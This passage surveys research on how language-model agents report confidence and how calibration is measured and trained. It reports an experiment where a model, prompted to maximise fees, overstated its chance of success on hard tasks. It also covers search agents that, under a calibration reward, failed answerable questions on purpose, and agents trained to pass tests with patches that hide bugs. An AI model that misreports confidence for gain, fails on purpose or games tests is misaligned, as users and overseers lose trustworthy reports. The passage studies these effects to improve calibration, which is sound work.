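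If all models judge difficulty in the same way and differ only in how readily they answer yes, then in any pair, the model that answers yes more often should do so on every question where the other does, plus some more. The answers came close to this pattern on SQuAD, a set of factual questions whose source passages the researchers had removed. One common factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence on SQuAD. The pattern was less clear on mathematics and programming.

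Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If confidence reflects individual ability, a model that predicts it can answer a question should do better on it than a model that predicts it can't. They measured agreement between differences in confidence and differences in performance with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH, an easier set. Among pairs with similar overall accuracy, the agreement disappeared except on MATH.

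The exception arose because models trained to reason often solved the problem while deciding whether they could solve it. The effect was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one other model, where the median tau was 0.129, and it wasn't significant in the remaining pairs.

The researchers also asked one or two models per set the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as a confidence score. They compared it with the average of all the models' single answers:

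| Questions | Model | AUROC, own 20 answers | AUROC, average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| SciCode (programming) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |

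The group predicted each model's successes at least about as well as the model did. But averaging many judges cancels their individual errors, so the group could predict better even if each model had information about itself that the group lacked. A better test for such information would check whether adding a model's own prediction to the group's improves accuracy.

The strongest objection is that the yes-or-no format hides differences in confidence. If one model would put its chance at 95% and another at 60%, both answer yes, and the pairwise test records no difference between them. Any information the models have about themselves may lie in those differences. Moran and Whiting avoided probabilities because different models use the scale differently, but a researcher could correct for that by ranking each model's numbers before comparing them. The 20 repeated answers recover some of the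 lost detail, but only for a few models, most of them older, and not in the pairwise test.

It's also debatable whether to discount a model's estimate of what it can do if the model formed it by attempting the task. Moran and Whiting treated the attempt as a confound because they wanted to measure self-knowledge without one. An engineer who already has a finished patch would be happy for the agent to base its estimate on the attempt.

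A researcher can run this test on agents with only two agents and a shared list of tasks. She computes the AUROC of the first agent's probabilities against its own outcomes, then against the second agent's outcomes. If the two values are about equal, the first agent's probabilities mostly measure how hard the tasks are. The engineer could still use them to choose which patches to review, but not to choose between agents.

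### When an honest number loses the work

In ordinary use, nobody pays agents by a proper scoring rule. If a user hands over a task only when the agent sounds confident, and the agent or its maker earns a fee for each task, then truthfully reporting a 15% chance of success means losing the fee.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model this situation. A finished task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which always works and costs 0.50 in effort, or pay the agent 0.10 and risk failure. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, she should delegate when

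$$p-0.10>1-0.50\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>0.60$$

The agent privately learns whether its chance of success is 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one) and reports one of these two numbers. It collects the fee even if it fails. Some agents always report honestly and others report whatever earns the most, and some get more easy tasks than others. The user doesn't know whether her agent is honest or how often it gets easy tasks, but she learns from its record over two rounds. If she does the task herself, she doesn't learn how the agent would have done.

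Universal honesty can't last. Suppose the user believes every report. An agent with a hard task can then report 85% and get the fee. It will probably fail, but honest agents also fail on 15% of their easy tasks, so the user attributes the failure to bad luck. Since the agent isn't penalized for lying, every agent that cares about fees will lie.

Once the user suspects this, reputation provides some restraint. Take an agent that will lose her trust if it fails after claiming 85%. Let $\delta$ be the weight it puts on the current fee, with $1-\delta$ on the next one. A false report earns the current fee for certain, and the next only if the hard task happens to succeed. A truthful report forgoes the current fee and secures the next. The lie pays when

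$$\delta+0.15\,(1-\delta)>1-\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\delta>0.46$$

A more patient agent lies about only some hard tasks, while an agent whose reputation would survive a failure lies about all of them. An agent may also understate its confidence, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

Suppose half the agents are honest, half the tasks are easy, and the other agents claim 85% on every task. Two-thirds of the 85% reports then come from easy tasks and one-third from hard ones, so the agents succeed on only 62% of the tasks they rate at 85%. Delegating is still worthwhile, but only just. A user who knows this can read "85%" as 62%, but she can't tell which reports are false.

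### What the model did with the incentive

Arghal and colleagues put GPT-OSS-120B in the agent's place and tested it on 100 combinations of beliefs and weights. They gave it the true probability each time, so it didn't have to estimate it. On hard tasks, it reported 85% in 56% of cases. On easy tasks, it reported the true probability 98% of the time. In cases where the agent should always exaggerate according to the theory, the model did so 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

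The prompt had a lot to do with this. It described the model as "STRATEGIC", stated that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and set it the goal of maximising its payoff, so the model was arguably just following instructions when it claimed 85%. The rate of exaggeration on hard tasks also varied with the wording, and was 86% under another version of the prompt. The experiment shows that this model can distort its confidence for gain when given that goal, but the study didn't test whether agents do so unprompted.

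In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. It answered each question once under a plain prompt and once inside the game, for 1,088 pairs of answers:

| Measure | Plain prompt | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
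| Accuracy at 90% confidence or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, mostly because the answers got worse. Confidence rose by about 3.5 points while accuracy fell by about 6, and Arghal and colleagues couldn't establish why. The loss of discrimination is more worrying for a user. In the game, 56% of the reported confidences were exactly 100%, so they were of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

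### Distorted reports and honest mistakes

A table of outcomes can't show whether an agent lied about its confidence or was mistaken. In the example above, tasks rated at 85% succeed 62% of the time. An honest agent that overestimates itself by 23 points would produce the same table as an agent that deliberately overstates its confidence.

An honest mistake should stay about the same whether or not anything depends on the number, while a strategic report should shift in whichever direction is rewarded. A researcher can therefore give the agent the same tasks with and without the incentive, as Arghal and colleagues did. But adding the incentive also changes the prompt, and in the stock experiment a remark about a phone battery was enough to move the probabilities. Reversing the incentive would be a better control. If the agent earns its fee when the user does the task herself, a strategic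 agent should understate its chances of success, while an effect of the longer prompt should push the numbers the same way as before.

A correction fitted to past outcomes works when an agent's mistake is stable, but it can go out of date when the agent reports strategically, because those reports can shift as soon as the stakes change. For example, a researcher who learned from the plain answers that reports of 90% or more are right 87% of the time would have overestimated the accuracy of the same reports in the game by 13 percentage points.

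However, overconfidence under a plain prompt doesn't prove that the model is making an honest error. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback could itself reward a model for sounding sure. That tendency would be present whether or not the prompt mentioned a fee, so none of these comparisons would detect it.

### What a researcher can check without outcomes

The sums of probabilities, the debaters' claims and the effect of an incentive are all visible before anyone knows a single result. So is a steady drift in average confidence during runs. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, works out how much such evidence can prove about calibration. Three invented agents that each rate many patches in separate conversations illustrate the main cases:

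| Agent | "It will pass" | "It will fail" | Patches that pass | Coherent? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 80% | Always 20% | 35% | Yes | No |
| B | 100% on those that pass, 0% on the rest | Always 50% | 50% | No | Yes |
| C | 70% on average | 50% on average | Unknown | No | No |

Agent A would pass every Dutch book test despite being 45 points overconfident, because coherence only requires its numbers to be consistent with each other.

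Agent B gives each patch a probability of passing, which is always 100% or 0%, and a probability of failing, which is always 50%. The two add up to 150% or 50%, so someone betting against the agent at those odds could always profit. Yet each set of answers is calibrated on its own, because patches rated at 100% always pass, those rated at 0% never do, and half of all patches fail. Incoherence on individual cases therefore doesn't prove that either set of numbers is miscalibrated.

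Agent C can't be calibrated, because its averages add up to 120%. If $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are its average probabilities of passing and failing, and $\bar y$ is the unknown share of patches that pass, then

$$\tfrac12\,\lvert\bar p-\bar y\rvert+\tfrac12\,\lvert\bar q-(1-\bar y)\rvert\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\lvert\bar p+\bar q-1\rvert$$

The right-hand side is 0.10, so the two averages are off by at least 10 points on average, whatever the test results are. The same reasoning gave the minimum overconfidence of the debaters. But we can't tell from the numbers which question the agent answers badly. It could be perfectly calibrated about passing and 20 points too high about failing. Most logs contain only the probability of passing, so there is nothing to compare it with. Kato proves that we can never refute calibration from the answers to one such question without outcomes.

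Other patterns in the answers can support a stronger conclusion than the averages alone, but averaging the incoherence of individual cases can overstate the calibration error it implies. In one of Kato's examples, that average is 0.19, while the implied calibration error is only 0.06. The profits in the stock experiment are averages of this kind, so they measure how incoherent the forecasts were and can't be read as a calibration error.

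Kato tested four models that return probabilities directly, on two sets of texts to classify. In all seven combinations that reached the final stage, the answers alone proved miscalibration of at least 0.03 to 0.19, depending on the combination. One of the four models was Jev, whose makers describe it as calibrated. Their documentation once included a question and its opposite whose probabilities totalled 119%, with advice not to expect separate answers to add up. As Agent B shows, a single such pair doesn't contradict the claim that Jev is calibrated, but Kato's results for many texts do.

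Coherence checks also offer little protection against an agent that benefits from misstating its confidence. An agent that claims an 85% chance of success on a hard task can answer 15% when asked how likely it is to fail. The two numbers will be coherent, and only a record of outcomes will show that they are false.

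## Training agents on the score of their stated confidence

Researchers can use a record of stated probabilities and outcomes to train an agent as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task several times, a program gives every attempt a reward, and training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. For coding and mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of stated confidence. A lucky guess at 99% therefore gets the same reward as a sound answer at 60%. Adding the score of the stated probability to the reward gives the agent an incentive to state accurate probabilities too.

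### Correctness minus squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (July 2025), and several later studies build on it. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=y-(c-y)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

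$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-\big[(c-p)^2+p(1-p)\big]=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

For any answer, the agent maximizes its expected score by stating $p$, the probability that the answer is right, as its confidence. Its expected score is then $p^2$, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

An agent could instead give an answer it knows to be wrong and state 0%, which is a perfect forecast. Under this reward it gains nothing, because it earns 0 and $p^2$ is never below 0. Under a logarithmic penalty, deliberate failure can pay. An honest agent then expects $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is often negative:

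| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Minus squared error | Minus logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| Deliberately wrong, stating 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the logarithmic penalty, failing on purpose is the better choice whenever the chance of being right, $p$, is below about 65%. Tripling the reward for a right answer lowers that threshold to about 13%. No finite reward lowers it to zero, because the expected penalty shrinks more slowly than $p$ as $p$ approaches zero.

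Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. In two-thirds of them they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model had something to be uncertain about. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
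|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The second row matches the scores a model would get by writing 100% after every answer. The new reward fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from matching average confidence to accuracy, since always stating 62% would have given a Brier score of about 0.24. The rise in AUROC shows that the model also learned to tell its better answers from its worse ones, and this carried over to the other sets. Calibration carried over less well. The ECE of 0.21 is about half the untrained model's but still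 poor.

Training on mathematics instead brought ECE on mathematics down to 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness-only reward. Starting with 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty gave the best calibration but made the model considerably less accurate on other subjects.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the confidence values that a model gives during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that confidence stays clustered at a few high values when the reward depends on the score of the stated confidence. The model seldom gives a wrong answer low confidence by chance, so training has few such cases to reinforce. Fine-tuning on confidence targets before reinforcement learning roughly doubled the number of different values the model gave per question. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes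 the same clustering on coding problems, where right and wrong answers still received the same few values after calibration training.

### Training on the probabilities of the numbers

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the need to try numbers one at a time. After the model has answered a question, they read the probability $q_i$ it assigns to each confidence $i$ from 0 to 100, and minimise

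$$\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

This loss is the squared error the model would get on average if it picked its number at random from those probabilities. After a wrong answer, training lowers the probability of every high number, including numbers the model would almost never have written. The loss is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to the true chance of being right, such as 67 for a chance of two in three. The answer is already fixed, so this loss does not reward the model for failing on purpose.

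The training questions again came from HotpotQA. The last two columns average the results on four other sets (school mathematics, trivia, questions that need implicit steps, and popular misconceptions):

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before | After | ECE on other sets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

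As with the reinforcement-learning reward, calibration improves much more on familiar questions than on new ones. Qwen improved far less than the other models, even on HotpotQA. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it trains only the confidence, whereas Damani and colleagues' reward also trains the answer.

### Agents that search and agents that run code

Agents came next. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a diagnostic agent with a reward modelled on a bet, which pays well for confident right answers and heavily penalises confident wrong ones. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, first asked what tools do to an agent's confidence. They took questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong in three set-ups and compared its average confidence in those wrong answers:

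| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, by prompting | Tool, after training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Python | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its mistakes, and running code made it less confident, though 87% confidence in a wrong answer is still far too high. Xuan and colleagues suggest that faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. This explanation is plausible, but the two tools were tested on different subjects, which may account for part of the difference.

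They then trained three small search agents with different rewards. When the reward was correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence, accuracy was lower than with ordinary training in eight of nine tests. For Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, accuracy dropped from 43% to 22%, while ECE improved from 0.53 to 0.09 and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.94.

This agent seems to have written only 0% or 100%, which would make its ECE and Brier score equal, and they are identical to three decimals on all three sets of questions. If so, its accuracy and AUROC imply that it wrote 0% on about 69% of the Natural Questions and got almost none of those right. Under ordinary training the agent answered 43% of all the questions correctly, so it was now failing many that it could have answered.

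This doesn't contradict the derivation above, which says where the reward is highest and nothing about how training gets there. At a fixed stated confidence $c$, the expected reward is

$$p^2-(c-p)^2=2pc-c^2$$

so an extra point of accuracy is worth $2c$. An overconfident agent can raise its reward quickly by lowering $c$. Once it writes 0%, a right answer and a wrong one both earn exactly 0, and nothing in the reward encourages it to be right.

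The remedy Xuan and colleagues propose is to guarantee that any right answer beats any wrong one:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\big(1-(1-c)^2\big) & \text{if right}\\ -\beta_2c^2 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

With this reward, all three agents stayed within one point of their ordinary accuracy or exceeded it. ECE fell in all nine tests, though only to between 0.11 and 0.33. If $\beta_1=\beta_2=\beta$, the formula equals $(1+\beta)y-\beta(c-y)^2$, which is the earlier reward with more weight on correctness. If the two differ, it is no longer a proper scoring rule, and the best number to state is no longer $p$. Training on the earlier reward with a third of the weight on the squared error also preserved most of the accuracy. A developer who sees accuracy collapse can therefore start by giving correctness more weight.

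The same training improved calibration in agents that run Python, but by a much smaller proportion on hard problems. ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500 and from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024.

### Training on the outcome of the whole run

These search agents state one confidence, about their final answer. Hathidara's agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, instead forecasts at every step how the whole run will turn out. The agent gets a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$ for each forecast $c$, where $Y$ is the outcome of the run, and another reward for succeeding. He trained it in ALFWorld, TextWorld and WebShop.

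In the first experiments the agent didn't act. It learned from recorded runs, with rewards for copying the recorded action, writing the confidence in the right format and predicting the outcome. He compared six ways of scoring the prediction on WebShop:

| Score for the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.88 |
| Squared error | 0.86 |
| Ranking only | 0.85 |
| Absolute error | 0.84 |
| Logarithmic | 0.83 |
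| Reward for good decisions | 0.82 |
| None | 0.56 |
| Untrained model | 0.50 |

The differences among the six are within the margin of error. Hathidara concludes that having some score matters more than which one, but AUROC can support that only for discrimination. It would not reveal that absolute error rewards exaggeration or that a ranking score ignores the level of the numbers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) makes a similar objection to another published reward based on an absolute difference. The training algorithm made a bigger difference than the choice of score. With the same reward, two closely related algorithms gave AUROCs of about 0.64 and 0.84, each averaged over two training runs.

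In the main experiment the agent acted in ALFWorld, making six runs at each task. A control agent got the same training with a reward for the format of the number and none for its accuracy. This separates learning to forecast from learning to write the number neatly. The early AUROC in the table covers the first three steps of each run:

| Reward for confidence | Runs that succeed | ECE | Brier | Early AUROC |
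|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| Format only | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.253 | 0.71 |
| Squared error, pulled towards 50% | 19.4% | 0.115 | 0.052 | 0.76 |
| The same, balanced between successes and failures | 19.7% | 0.114 | 0.054 | 0.77 |
| Squared error, spread around the group average | 18.9% | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| Balanced and spread | 20.3% | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.74 |

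ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with each of the four calibration rewards, but not in the control. Accuracy didn't collapse here, whereas it had for the search agents with almost the same basic reward.

ECE fell mostly because the agents learned how rarely they succeed. Failed runs are longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always writing 5.7% would have given an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, about as good as the trained agents. In the first three steps, where the success rate was 20%, always writing that rate would have given a Brier score of 0.161. The trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, so their confidence was only slightly more informative than the average success rate.

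The pull towards 50% also explains why two of the rewards ended with twice the ECE of the others. Hathidara added it to stop confidence from collapsing to 0% or 100%. At the weight he used, an agent that believes a run has a 5.7% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by writing about 18%, so the combined reward is not proper even though it contains a proper score.

Training mostly improved the agent's ability to distinguish tasks it would solve from tasks it would fail. Before training, the agent wrote exactly 50% at the first step on every task in a check of 64. After training, its first number separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.70. But the agent became no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. That AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, and none of the four rewards met the success criterion set in advance.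 In TextWorld, the same measure rose by 0.27 at the first step, but the improvement vanished over the full run.

These results come from small models, and the main experiment used only one training run per reward, so another random seed could easily change the order of the four rewards. A 14-billion-parameter version also improved, from an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73, but it was tested on fewer cases.

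### What a trained number tracks

An agent can learn to predict its failures in at least two ways. It can learn which kinds of task it tends to fail, or it can detect that it is undecided. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, separated the two by training ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The prediction came from a simple readout of the models' internal activity, not from text they wrote.

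The researchers compared the prediction with that probability, which they call accuracy, and with the consistency of the answer:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives 91% to a wrong option and 3% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 3% but its consistency is 71%. A model that based its confidence on its consistency would be badly overconfident here.

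Training raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics held out of training. (The 0.04 is for numbers that the untrained models wrote, so the format changed as well.) But on medical and general science questions, the trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the held-out questions closely resembled the training ones, confidence followed accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, confidence again followed consistency.

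The trend also held for individual questions. The further a question was from the training data, the closer the model's stated confidence was to the consistency of its answers. The models also learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy only later. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although it consistently answered many of them wrong.

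The two signals differ only in degree, because a good model is usually right when it is consistent, so they overlap a lot. The models answered without reasoning or tools, but the result fits what happened in ALFWorld, where the test tasks resembled the training tasks and the agent mainly learned which ones it would fail. If the result holds for coding agents, training on familiar repositories would teach an agent which bugs in those repositories are hard. On an unfamiliar repository, its confidence would mostly reflect how consistently it chose the same fix, so a wrong fix that it chose consistently would still get a high number.

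### Models that return only a probability

Some developers have replaced the written number with typed decision models, which return probabilities without writing anything. Such a model receives text or data, a question and a fixed list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. The best-known is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in early access on 15 September 2026. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile from a conference organiser, Jev can choose among named options, rate something against a rubric, or estimate the probability that a statement is true. TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions.

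For the first two kinds of question, Jev also returns a "confidence" that summarises how concentrated its probabilities are. This is close to what Yax and colleagues call consistency. A calibration study should record the probability of the chosen answer instead.

TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture or the details of its training, as Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, point out. They analyse an open imitation that picks an option $a$ at random according to its probabilities $p_a$ and gets a reward of $c_a-p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. On average, this moves the model by

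$$\sum_a p_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla\ln p_a=-\tfrac12\nabla\sum_a(p_a-c_a)^2$$

which is half the step that would directly reduce the Brier score. Reinforcement learning is therefore unnecessary when the right answer is known for every training case. It is useful when the developer sees only the result of the option taken. For example, sending a bug to one team reveals whether that team could fix it, but nothing about the others.

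Antunes and colleagues trained their own model directly on scoring rules to route legal documents within one organisation. By design, reordering the options doesn't change the model's answers, whereas it changed 41% of a small ordinary language model's answers. Calibration was less robust. A correction fitted on synthetic cases reduced ECE from 0.19 to 0.03 on similar cases, but nearly doubled the logarithmic loss on one public question set. They also cite an independent test in which swapping the descriptions attached to "yes" and "no" changed about half of Jev's answers.

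In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) used a similar loss to train a model that passes its input through the same layers up to eight times before it answers. When a question lacked the evidence needed to decide, the training target was an equal probability for every option, so the model learned when to be unsure. On 10,027 test questions, accuracy rose from 70.4% after three passes to 72.0% after eight, but ECE rose from 0.082 to 0.093. The extra passes kept raising the model's confidence after most answers had settled. Jev's accuracy was 78.9%, higher than that of any model they trained.

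A developer could give such a model a coding agent's patch and ask for the probability that the patch will pass the hidden tests. The answer may be a good forecast, but it can't show how well the agent judges its own work because it comes from an outside reviewer.

### Calibration data after training

Training on the score changes what a good calibration result means. An ECE of 0.05 shows how well a coding agent judges its work if nobody has trained it to state probabilities. If a developer has trained it on the squared error of those probabilities, the same ECE on similar bugs mainly shows that the training worked. To find out whether the agent can judge anything else, researchers need to test it on kinds of task that the training left out, such as another programming language or a different type of work.

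The confidence an agent learns to state also depends on how its work was judged during training. Suppose the training tests accept patches that hide an error message without fixing its cause. An agent that learns this will state 95% confidence in such patches, and about 95% of them will pass the tests. A researcher who scores the agent with the same tests will find excellent calibration, even though the bugs will still be there after an engineer merges the patches.

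Training can also change measures of confidence other than the stated number. Before training, the spread of token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three of Hathidara's environments. After training on recorded runs, that spread had shrunk to about a sixth of its earlier size, and its AUROC had fallen to 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in WebShop. In those two environments, token probabilities now tended to indicate higher confidence on steps from runs that failed, so researchers could no longer have used them as an independent check on stated confidence.

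An agent can also improve its calibration by changing how it does the task, as the search agents did when they gave up on questions. A calibration study of a trained agent therefore needs the success rate before and after training, and the Brier score of a forecast that always states the new rate. It also needs new outcomes whenever the developer trains the agent further. A later round that rewards only correctness could raise the success rate and push stated confidence back towards 100%, and the earlier version's calibration table would then be wrong about both.
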